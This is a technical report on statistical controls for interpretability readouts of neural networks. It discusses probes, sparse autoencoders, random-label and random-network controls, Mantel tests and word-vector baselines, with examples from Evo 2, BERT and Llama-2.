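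The second term is a reconstruction error. Many embeddings have the same ten coordinates, so $W$ has no true inverse. The pseudoinverse $W^{+}$ picks the shortest embedding with those coordinates, and the term measures how much of the original embedding it misses. The term favours directions in which species differ a lot. It is also the basis for Goodfire's report that the ten dimensions capture about 70% of the variance. The factor $\alpha$ sets the term's weight, and Goodfire found that a small value was enough and that the results were not sensitive to it.

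The method resembles the structural probe for grammar, but it uses angles instead of squared distances and adds the reconstruction term. In *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2*, the reconstruction error stayed near 0.002 while the total loss fell from about 6 to 1, so almost all of the decrease came from the distance term. The ARENA participants suggest that a better choice of $\alpha$ might have improved their weaker result.

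### Finding structure before using labels

Other methods describe the activations first and bring in the reference afterwards. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. A plot of the first two or three components shows the vectors undistorted from one side, but it can hide structure that lies along the other components. Earlier researchers had plotted the days of the week and the months in the language model Mistral 7B along two components and seen circles. Modell and colleagues added a third component and found that the circles weave up and down along it. The largest components are also not always the meaningful ones, as the two-token state names in Gemma show.

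UMAP links near neighbours in the full space, then arranges the points in two or three dimensions so that linked points attract each other and others repel. Neighbours mostly stay together, but UMAP distorts other structure. The gaps between clusters, and the clusters' sizes and densities, can all be products of the arrangement, and they change with the settings and the random starting point. Data that varies continuously can also appear as separate clusters.

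A UMAP plot is weak evidence of how well distances in a subspace match phylogenetic distances. Researchers who tried to reproduce Goodfire's study judged the plot of their ten-dimensional subspace qualitatively similar to Goodfire's, though with a less clear tree. But distances in their subspace correlated with phylogenetic distance only about half as strongly as in Goodfire's study.

A sparse autoencoder goes further and breaks each activation vector into parts that researchers can try to interpret. It's a second, small network, trained to rebuild the first network's activations $x$ from a long list of numbers that are nearly all zero:

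$$f = \sigma(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat x = W_d f + b_d .$$

Each entry of $f$ is called a feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat x$. In BatchTopK, the version Goodfire used for Evo 2, $\sigma$ keeps the $kB$ largest entries across a batch of $B$ tokens and sets the rest to zero. Tokens therefore have $k$ active features on average, but a complicated token can have more.

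Goodfire and the Arc Institute trained this autoencoder on layer 26 with a billion tokens, half from bacteria and archaea and half from organisms with cell nuclei. It turns 4,096 activations into 32,768 features. The training used no biological labels. Afterwards, the researchers looked for features that were more active in DNA with a given annotation and measured the match with an F1 score, which combines precision $p$ (the share of the feature's activity that falls on the annotation) and recall $r$ (the share of the annotation that it covers):

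$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r} .$$

A feature that covers 80% of the annotated regions but is wrong half the time scores 0.62.

Brixi and colleagues found features in Evo 2 for coding sequences, for introns (stretches that cells cut out of a gene's RNA) and for the first bases after an intron. These features also marked out genes in the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in Evo 2's training data. Another feature, 19746, is active on prophages, viral DNA that has become part of a bacterial genome. It is also active on spacers, the short sequences in CRISPR arrays that bacteria copy from viruses. It stayed active when the researchers scrambled the spacers, which they take as evidence that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses and hasn't just memorised viral sequences. The feature can therefore respond to the layout of the array without any viral sequence in it, so "prophage" is only an approximate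 label.

Searching 32,768 features creates the same problem as choosing the best of 32 layers, on a larger scale. If each unrelated feature had one chance in a thousand of appearing to match an annotation, about 33 would, so a match needs testing on new data. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested feature 19746 this way. The feature was clean in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average Matthews correlation (0 for chance, 1 for perfect detection) was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a neural network trained to detect prophages using Evo 2. That is a good score for a feature learned without labels, but the feature's name makes it sound more reliable than it is.

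Guntoro and colleagues also tried the autoencoder on resistance genes. They found two features that were more active on genes for resistance to macrolides, a class of antibiotics, but they used the same data to choose the features and to display them. Their probes gave more consistent results. They note that the comparison wasn't fair, because they trained the probes on the target data and used the autoencoder as it was.

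An autoencoder also treats each feature as a single direction. A circle of months needs at least two directions, so the autoencoder may split it across several features, each covering part of the year. Goodfire has since proposed block-sparse featurizers, which use subspaces of several dimensions, and reports that they recover artificial curved shapes much more accurately.

### Why the geometry arises

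Distances between activations could in principle have nothing to do with distances between the things they stand for. Modell and colleagues show that a modest assumption is enough to connect them. They treat a quantity such as the date as a set of values with a distance $d$ between any two, and assume that each value has its own unit vector, which changes continuously with the value. They also assume that, for values close together, cosine similarity depends only on distance and falls as distance grows:

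$$\cos\theta = g(d^2), \qquad g(0)=1, \quad g'(0)<0 .$$

The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is $2-2\cos\theta$, which for a small step is approximately $-2g'(0)\,d^2$, so the step has length approximately $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;d$. This constant factor is the same for every small step along a path, so shortest paths among the vectors are proportional to shortest paths among the values. The argument relies on cosine similarity only between nearby points, which justifies measuring distance through neighbours instead of straight across.

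Modell and colleagues tested the prediction on 365 dates in an OpenAI embedding model, where path lengths correlated at 0.97 with days apart around the year. In GPT-2, the years 1900 to 1999 were in almost perfect order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but path length was not proportional to the number of years because recent years were further apart. The researchers then replaced each year by $\log(2019-\text{year})$, where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, and got a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

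A model trained on recent text might plausibly separate recent years more than earlier ones, but the researchers chose this scale after the first one failed. A stricter test would fix the formula in advance and apply it to a model with a different release date.

Modell and colleagues assume that nearby values have similar vectors. Karkada and colleagues explain why they would, starting from how often words occur near each other. Simple word-embedding methods such as word2vec choose vectors whose dot products approximate

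$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j} ,$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur close together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their overall frequencies. Suppose that for the four seasons this value is 2 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. The vectors $(1,1,0)$, $(1,0,1)$, $(1,-1,0)$ and $(1,0,-1)$ have exactly these dot products. The first coordinate is the same for all four, and the other two place the seasons evenly around a circle.

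The circle appears because the association between two seasons depends only on how far apart they are, a property called translation symmetry. Karkada and colleagues prove that for any evenly spaced cycle with this symmetry, the coordinates are sines and cosines. When the association falls off exponentially with distance, as it roughly does for months and years in Wikipedia, the slowest waves have the largest amplitude. The first two coordinates then form a circle, and the faster waves add ripples. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve.

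The same result explains why a linear probe can recover a date or a position on a map. A weighted sum of enough waves approximates a straight line. Halving the theory's bound on the squared error requires twice as many coordinates for a one-dimensional quantity such as the year, and four times as many for latitude and longitude.

The predicted shapes match those of vectors trained on Wikipedia and, more loosely, those of Gemma 2 2B's activations. Some of the observed shapes also depart from symmetry. For example, the Wikipedia curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which have disproportionately many articles.

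Karkada and colleagues then removed the evidence that seemed to produce the circle. In the table of co-occurrences for 25,000 words, they set every pair of months to the value expected if the two were unrelated. The months' 1,000-dimensional vectors still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the removed values.

Other words supply the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". Season affects so many words that changing 144 entries in a table of 625 million barely alters its main patterns. Even a table of just the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but a table with number words such as "one" and "two" was not. Compression also matters, because with as many dimensions as words, the vectors could reproduce the altered entries exactly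 and the circle would disappear.

On this account, the ripples are a by-product of the statistics, but Modell and colleagues suggest that they may also be useful. A weighted sum can recover the date from a simple arc but not, for example, the square of the date. Bending the curve into more dimensions gives the next layer access to more functions of the date. The two explanations are compatible, since a network can use a shape that arose from the statistics. But a circle or smooth curve alone is not evidence that the network computes with it, because word vectors form the same shapes without performing any computation.

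Neither theory yet accounts for the bacterial tree in Evo 2. Karkada and colleagues prove their results for word vectors and continuous quantities, and list hierarchies among the structures still unexplained. Goodfire guesses that related species require similar predictions, so training pulls their embeddings together and pushes those of distant species apart. The experiment with the months suggests a simpler possibility. A species' ancestry affects the frequencies of many short DNA words at once, much as the season affects those of many ordinary words. If this effect produces the geometry, vectors trained only on which short DNA words occur near each other should also place related bacteria close together.

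## Controls for chance: random labels, random networks and related data points

Each choice described in the previous section, such as the layer or the number of neighbours, gives a readout another chance to score well by luck. A flexible probe can also learn the target from its fitting examples, and an untrained network still passes on much of the information in its input. Researchers measure these effects by disrupting one part of the analysis, such as the labels or the network's weights, and checking how much of the score remains.

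### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can predict parts of speech even if the network represents no grammar. If the activations reveal which word they belong to, the probe can memorise from its training examples that "dog" is a noun and "the" is a determiner. It will then be right about most words in new sentences.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this kind of memorising in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. In a *control task*, each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it everywhere. If "dog" gets tag 7, it has tag 7 in every sentence. The network can't have learned these tags in training, because Hewitt and Liang made them up afterwards, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as

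$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% of random tags. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer correctly predicted 97.3% of the real tags and 92.8% of the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The two probes look almost identical if we compare only their accuracy on the real tags.

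Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe had slightly lower accuracy (96.6%) but higher selectivity (31.4) on ELMo's second layer than on the first. One explanation is that the first layer identifies individual words more clearly, which helps a probe predict both real and random tags. Neither score is enough to determine which layer represents parts of speech better.

The random-label control works for words because most words in a test sentence also appear in the fitting sentences, so a probe can reuse the tags it memorised. But each species in Goodfire's bacteria data has only one embedding. If we gave every species a random number, no probe could predict the numbers of held-out species, however much it had memorised.

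### How much information, or how easy to extract?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected to restricting the probe in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Their argument builds on the limit described earlier: a network's activations $R$ can't contain more information about the tags $T$ than the sentence $S$ does. A probe $q$ gives a lower bound on the amount they do contain:

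$$H(T) - H_q(T\mid R) \;\le\; I(T;R) \;\le\; I(T;S), \qquad H_q(T\mid R) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(T\mid R)\right].$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about a tag in bits before we look at the activations, and $H_q$ is the probe's average loss in bits. A more accurate probe has a smaller loss, which brings the lower bound closer to the true value. So researchers who want to measure information should use the best probe they can find, whether or not it is selective.

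This argument implies that if the activations preserve the whole sentence, they contain exactly as much information about its parts of speech, or any other property, as the sentence itself does. In that case, the amount of information can't be used to determine what the network learned. Networks can still differ in how easily a probe can extract that information.

Voita and Titov (2020) turned ease into a number in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Suppose we want to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. We send them in blocks. Before each block after the first, both sides fit the same probe to the labels sent so far, and its predictions compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. With $K$ classes and $m$ blocks that end at labels $t_1,\dots,t_m$, the description length is

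$$L = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j\mid r_j),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probe fitted to the first $t_i$ labels, and $y_j$ and $r_j$ are the label and activations of example $j$.

An invented example with 1,000 yes-or-no labels, half of them "yes", shows how the two measures differ. The last two columns give the average number of bits per label.

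| Labels sent | Labels used to fit the probe | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total bits | | 220 | 370 |

With 400 fitting examples, both probes have a loss of 0.1 bits per label. By the formula of Pimentel and colleagues, each network's activations contain at least $1-0.1=0.9$ bits about each label, so we can't use this formula to tell the networks apart. The description lengths differ because the probe on network A needs fewer examples to reach this loss. Describing the labels without the activations would take 1,000 bits.

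Random tags have a long description even when a flexible probe eventually learns them, because the probe can't predict a word's tag until it has seen that word. Voita and Titov found that description length distinguished real tags from random ones even when a probe predicted both with similar accuracy. The length depends on the kind of probe, the size of the blocks and the number of examples, so it's only useful for comparing networks measured in the same way.

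I think Pimentel and colleagues' argument about information is right, but control tasks still have a use. The argument implies that selectivity measures how a probe gets its score, not how much information the network encodes.

### Which items should get random labels?

Researchers now attach random labels to whatever a probe might recognise instead of the target. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied the intermediate steps a language model writes before it answers a question. They copied the activations at each token of these steps into a second run, in which the same model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activations "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't. Linear probes learned to predict this label on 25 tasks.

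Activations from early in the text recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a token's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas made two kinds of control label to test for this. For the *origin control*, they gave all activations at the same position the same random label, so a probe could succeed only by identifying positions. For the *within-position control*, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. This kept each position's real success rate but randomized which questions succeeded there.

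| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The scores are average AUCs, where 0.5 is chance. The probes can identify positions to some extent, but this helps little with the real labels, since the same position succeeds for some questions and fails for others. On individual tasks, Llama's probes had almost the same AUC for multistep arithmetic (0.879) and navigation (0.890), but the origin control reached 0.747 on arithmetic and only 0.601 on navigation. Position is therefore a more serious rival explanation for the arithmetic result.

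*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used random labels to test the effect of probe size. The probes used the representations of a robot's control model to predict how much of a task remained. Probes with between 0 and 1,024 hidden units were fitted to the true labels, then to labels shuffled across all recorded moments. The true labels gave much better scores than the shuffled ones, even with the largest probes.

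Bhardwaj and colleagues' comparison of real and shuffled labels is weaker evidence than it seems. They measured errors on the recordings used to fit the probe and on held-out ones. No probe can predict shuffled labels on held-out recordings, so the gap between real-label and shuffled-label errors would be large there regardless of how much the probe could memorise. Only the gap on the fitting recordings measures the probe's capacity to memorise.

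Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, give a related reason for not using control tasks. They probed language models for the number of times a letter occurs in a word, such as the two p's in "apple", and tested the probes only on words that were not used to fit them. A control task would give each word a random tag, so the tags of the test words would be unpredictable and selectivity would just be accuracy minus chance. At the last token of a word, their linear probes were right more than 80% of the time at most layers.

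Datta and colleagues are right that memorising whole words can't explain this, but they go too far in calling the problem "structurally eliminated", because a new word can share parts with an old one. "Counting" and "mounting" could fall on opposite sides of the split, and both contain two n's. If a model splits off the ending "ing" as a token, the probe reads the same last token for both words. The probes for single tokens avoid most of this problem, because every test token is new. The paper compares the two kinds of probe in Qwen2.5-3B, where the single-token probes scored above 90% in the early layers.

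A control task could still suit the word-level probes if it assigned random labels to the last tokens of words instead of to the words themselves. Its score on new words would measure how much a probe can gain by recognising endings. In general, random labels are informative when they are assigned to something that recurs in the test data.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time, which tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests, found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

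Its main example is a copy of BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this untrained network and averaged the activations over each sentence. Some principal components correlated with whether a review was positive or negative, with p-values below 0.05. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

The researchers expect the correlations to disappear once they correct for having tested many components at many layers, but the probe's success is probably genuine. Even a random network gives different words different vectors, so averaging these over a sentence produces roughly a weighted sum of its word frequencies, just as averaging over DNA preserved the frequencies of short DNA words. A probe can learn from this sum that reviews containing "awful" tend to be negative.

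*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways such analyses go wrong. Some of the examples below come from earlier in this report.

| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or an uncorrected search | Components of a random BERT that correlate with sentiment |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly | A linear probe for black and white discs in Othello-GPT |
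| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two brackets-in-order and bracket-count accounts of the same depth readings |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The measured quantity is not the one the claim is about | Decodable latitude as evidence that a network computes latitude |

The random BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem, and comparison with a random network doesn't solve it. Suppose two units each copy a network's input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that includes either unit alone predicts every output correctly, so we can't tell from more data of the same kind which explanation is right. Setting each unit to 1 in turn, while the input is 0, would show that both affect the output.

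#### Testing against random networks

The paper's appendix gives a test for the simpler problem. Researchers analyse the trained network and $B$ random versions of it in exactly the same way. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the trained network's score and $T_b$ is the score of random version $b$, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1+\#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. With 20, it is about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

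The researchers tried the test on three targets, using 100 random networks for each. For the sentiment of 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. For parts of speech in 500 sentences, only the middle layers beat the random networks, and their margin was much smaller than their margin over always guessing the most common tag.

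Despite the sentiment result, BERT may have learned something about sentiment. With tenfold cross-validation, each probe had 900 sentences to fit 768 weights, so the test may have been too weak to detect what training added. The later layers did show a rising advantage over the random networks.

The third target was the latitude and longitude of places, in a small language model called Pythia-160M. This time the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones.

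The paper reports the differences as $Z$ scores, which normally means

$$Z = \frac{T_{\text{obs}} - \text{mean}(T_b)}{\text{standard deviation}(T_b)} .$$

The word vectors were about 100 standard deviations better than random guessing, and the final trained layers were about 25 standard deviations better than the random layers. A difference of 25 standard deviations can be a small improvement if the random networks all have similar scores. The paper describes the improvement as slight but still concludes that the model learns to encode space "explicitly". The result shows only that the trained layers make location easier to decode than random layers do, and much of the information was already in the word vectors.

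Randomising the whole network measures the effect of all its training, while keeping the trained word vectors and randomising the rest isolates the effect of training the layers above them. The paper also suggests rotating the activations at random. This helps test claims about individual units, but it is useless for a ridge probe on unscaled activations. If a rotation $Q$ turns $a$ into $Qa$, replacing the probe's weights $w$ with $Qw$ leaves the readings and the penalty unchanged, because $(Qw)^\top Qa = w^\top a$ and $\lVert Qw\rVert = \lVert w\rVert$.

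The natural comparison for the bacterial tree is a copy of Evo 2 with random weights. Its species averages would still reflect base frequencies, so the distances between them might correlate with the tree well above zero. The difference between the trained and random networks' correlations would be a better measure of what Evo 2 learned than the trained network's correlation alone.

### Millions of pairs from 2,400 species

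A p-value also depends on how many independent observations there are, and distances make this number look far too large. With 2,400 species there are

$$\frac{2{,}400 \times 2{,}399}{2} = 2{,}878{,}800$$

pairs, but each species appears in 2,399 of them. One unusual embedding changes all 2,399 distances at once. There are at most 2,400 independent units, and probably far fewer, because the species are related to each other.

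For $n$ independent observations, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about $1/\sqrt n$. If we treated every pair as independent, the standard error would be 0.0006, and a correlation of 0.005 would be more than eight standard errors from zero. With 2,400 independent observations, the standard error would be about 0.02, and the same correlation would be about a quarter of a standard error from zero.

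Other kinds of data have the same problem. Mehrafarin and Konstas had 1.77 million labelled activations per layer for Llama, but these came from only 9,120 questions. They kept all the activations from a question together when they split the data into fitting and test sets.

#### The Mantel test

The Mantel test deals with pairs by shuffling the species instead of the distances. It has five steps:

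1. Put the reference distances in one table and the network's distances in another, with the species in the same order.
2. Calculate the correlation between the two tables, counting each pair once.
3. Shuffle the species names in one table, moving each species' row and column together.
4. Calculate the correlation again, and repeat the shuffling many times.
5. Count how often a shuffled correlation is at least as high as the original, and calculate the p-value with the formula above.

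Moving rows and columns together matters because it keeps each table a possible set of distances. It breaks only the match between the tables.

An example with four imaginary species shows the effect. On the tree, A–B and C–D are 1 unit apart and the other four pairs are 3 apart. The network's distances are 1.1 for A–B, 0.9 for C–D, and 2.9, 3.1, 3.0 and 3.0 for the rest. The correlation between the two sets of distances is 0.996, and a standard test that treats the six pairs as independent gives a p-value below 0.0001.

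Four species can form two close pairs in only three ways, so 8 of the 24 possible orders of their names leave the tree's distances unchanged and give the same correlation. The exact p-value is therefore 8/24, or one third, which is the chance that a random guess about which species belong together would do as well.

If the readout involves fitting, we have to repeat the fitting after every shuffle. For example, Goodfire's map to ten coordinates can fit a shuffled tree as accurately as the real one if there are more dimensions than species and the reconstruction term has little weight. A correlation of 0.98 on the species used for fitting could then be common among shuffled trees, so the test should use held-out species.

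#### When shuffling breaks too much

The Mantel test assumes that species are interchangeable if the two tables are unrelated. Species on a tree don't satisfy this assumption. For example, the network's distances might reflect only a difference in base composition between two clades of 100 species each, caused by a single change in the ancestor of one clade. Pairs from different clades would then be farther apart in both tables than pairs from the same clade. Shuffling the 200 species would destroy this pattern, so the p-value would be as small as it can be, even though the whole result comes from one change on one branch.

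A small p-value shows that the match isn't a random pairing of names. But almost any inherited property of DNA would pass that test, so passing it is very weak evidence that a network represents the tree.

*Blocked permutation* keeps some of the structure. In the example, we would shuffle species only within their own clade. Every shuffled version would then contain the gap between the clades, so a small p-value would require the network's distances to match the tree inside the clades too. The within-position control for intermediate steps works the same way, with positions as the blocks.

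To test the deep branches, we can instead shuffle whole groups. For example, we could average the distances between each pair of families, then shuffle the families. This keeps the relationships within each family out of the test, but it leaves fewer ways to shuffle. Four groups have only 24 orders, so the p-value can't be lower than about 0.042. Grouping species into blocks also doesn't guarantee independence, since species within a clade still have closer and more distant relatives.

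Mehrafarin and Konstas used group shuffling to find out whether their probes transferred better between tasks that need the same type of reasoning. They tested a probe from each of the 25 tasks on each of the others, which gives 600 scores. For Llama, the average AUC was 0.710 between tasks of the same type and 0.654 between tasks of different types. The 600 scores aren't independent, because each task appears in 48 of them, so they shuffled the reasoning types across the 25 tasks. None of 100,000 shuffles produced as large a difference.

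### Searching many layers

Even a valid test gives false positives when researchers repeat it. If none of a network's 32 layers contains the target, testing each at a threshold of 0.05 gives $32\times0.05=1.6$ false positives on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is $1-0.95^{32}$, or 81%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their false positives tend to occur together, but the average is still 1.6.

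The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0016 for 32 layers. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times $0.05/m$, and accepts that result and all those before it. If the tests are independent, this procedure keeps the expected share of false positives among the accepted results to at most 5%.

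These corrections can be too strict for a small number of random networks. With 100 of them, no p-value can fall below 0.0099, so no layer can pass the Bonferroni threshold for 32 layers. That would take at least 639. Comparing the trained network's highest score across all layers with the highest score of each random network needs fewer random networks. Each score is then the highest of 32, so the comparison already accounts for the number of layers, and 20 random networks are enough to reach 0.05.

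Jiang points out that when a probe reaches its maximum score on several layers, the software's tie-breaking rule determines which one is called "best". An experiment that then alters only that layer is testing an arbitrarily chosen one. Reporting the scores of all layers makes such ties visible.

Each control addresses a different way of getting a high score by chance, but none compares the network with simple features of its input, such as base frequencies.

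| Control | Explanation it rules out | What could still explain the score |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels for recurring items, such as words | The probe memorised a label for each item | Something else in the activations that correlates with the target |
| Description length | The probe succeeds only because it had many examples to learn from | A rival quantity that is equally easy to decode |
| Labels shuffled within each position | The probe detects only the position | Other differences between questions |
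| Network with random weights | The architecture and input produce the score without any training | Training on something related to the target |
| Trained word vectors with random layers | The word vectors alone produce the score | A rival quantity that the trained layers make easier to decode |
| Species shuffled across the whole tree | The two sets of distances match by a chance pairing of species | One inherited difference between large groups |
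| Species shuffled within clades | The match comes only from differences between clades | Inherited differences between smaller groups |
| Correction for the number of layers | The best layer won by luck | Any confound that affects the trained network's score |

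## Controls for simpler explanations: what the input already predicts

Even if a probe passes every test in the previous section, simple features of the input may predict the target almost as well as the network's activations. In Pythia-160M, for example, much of the information about places' locations was already in the word vectors. To find out how much a network adds, researchers run the same readout on features computed without a deep network, such as word vectors or base counts, and compare the scores.

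Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities from the activations of several language models, including BERT and GPT-2, and from Word2Vec's word vectors, which don't depend on the surrounding sentence. The predictions were off by 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres on average, and the language models did little better than Word2Vec.

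### Choosing a fair baseline

The difference between the two probes' scores measures what the network adds only if both probes use the same items, the same split into fitting and held-out cases, the same kind of decoder and a similar number of dimensions.

A baseline's score can depend heavily on which items are tested. The preprint *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) fitted linear probes to GloVe, another set of fixed word vectors. On 100 cities from around the world, the probes reached an R² of 0.71 for latitude and 0.78 for longitude. Barenholtz compared these scores with a language model's 0.91 on a much larger set of places. The mismatch seems to have favoured the word vectors, which scored only 0.47 and 0.53 on the larger set. Its lakes, counties and railway stations are evidently harder to place than famous cities. Barenholtz had argued that the mismatch probably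 worked against the word vectors, since their probe had fewer examples to learn from.

Which features predict best can depend on the probe. Liétard and colleagues measured how much of the error each probe removed, compared with the same probe fitted to shuffled coordinates. For cities, a small neural network probe removed 66.6% of the error with Word2Vec features and 58.5% with features from BERT-large, the best language model. A linear probe removed 49.8% with Word2Vec and 55.5% with BERT-large.

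Dimension matters because a probe with more inputs has more weights to fit. Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, has 4,096 activations per token, while GloVe vectors have 300 numbers. Barenholtz therefore also reduced Llama's activations to their 300 largest principal components. The R² for latitude fell from 0.88 to 0.86, so the extra dimensions explain very little of Llama's advantage over GloVe.

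Even with all of this matched, subtracting one score from the other can mislead. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of activations that encode a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't determine it. Suppose 90 of 100 test words each have only one possible part of speech, and the other ten are equally likely to be nouns or verbs. A probe on word vectors gets all of the 90 right and about half of the ten, for a score of 95. A probe on the activations gets the ten right but has to guess the rest, so it might score 55. The activations then appear to be 40 points worse than the word vectors, although they contain exactly the information the word vectors lack.

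Their solution is to give the second probe both sets of features:

$$\text{simple gain} = S(R) - S(B), \qquad \text{conditional gain} = S([B;R]) - S(B).$$

Here $S$ is a probe's score, $B$ the baseline features, $R$ the activations, and $[B;R]$ the two vectors joined end to end. In the example, the joint probe gets all 100 words right, so the conditional gain is 5 points.

This helps answer which of ELMo's two layers represents parts of speech better, a question that control tasks left open. The simple gain over ELMo's input vectors is 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. The conditional gains are 0.22 and 0.20, which halves the gap. So part of the second layer's deficit was information that the input vectors already supplied.

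### Place and time in Llama-2

The best-known result of this kind comes from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They ran the names of places, people, works of art and news stories through the Llama-2 models, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and fitted ridge probes to predict coordinates or dates from those activations. The world dataset had 39,585 places, and the historical one had 37,539 people who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. To avoid having near-duplicates in both the training and test sets, they put all works by the same artist in one set, and did the same for buildings in the same New York complex.

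| Target (R² on held-out items) | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, whole world | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Coordinates, United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Coordinates, New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Year of death, historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Release date, songs, books and films | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Publication date, news headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

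Probe scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes with a hidden layer scored hardly any better than linear ones. Gurnee and Tegmark took the results as evidence that language models learn more than a large collection of superficial statistics, and that they have "basic ingredients of a world model". Critics objected more to this inference than to the results. Marcus wrote in *muddles about models* that he had little doubt about the results, but that a correlation with space or time is not a model of either.

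Some place names partly reveal the location that the probe is meant to predict. About a quarter of the names in the world places dataset originally ended with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed these to the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not be the name of a state. But "Iowa" still came earlier in the input, where the network could use it. A baseline that is also given the word "Iowa" shows how much the state name helps.

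### What word vectors recover

Barenholtz ran that baseline on Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures, using their split and averaging the vectors of the words in each name. With GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText vectors, R² ranged from 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and from 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. So word vectors alone account for more than half of what the probes recover from Llama-2.

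To see where this information comes from, Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors are most similar to the names of places at one end of the map. Eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", western places to the names of American universities, and southern places to "mozambican" and "dengue". No single word's similarity correlates with latitude or longitude above 0.45, but a probe can combine thousands of these associations. Karkada and colleagues explain more generally that this works because how often words occur together depends on the distance between the things they name.

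An averaged vector can't distinguish between things that share a name. "Paris" in a news corpus may be the French capital, a town in Texas or a person. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which has vectors for words and separate vectors for the subjects of Wikipedia articles, so Paris, France, and Paris, Texas, have different vectors. The table covers only the held-out items that have an entity vector (5,984 places and 4,707 people). These items are easier for every method, so the scores are a little higher than on the full set.

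| Features | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | Correlation within countries | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, word average | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, word average | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.12 / 0.08 | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, word average | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.65 | 150 years |
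| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 | 84 years |

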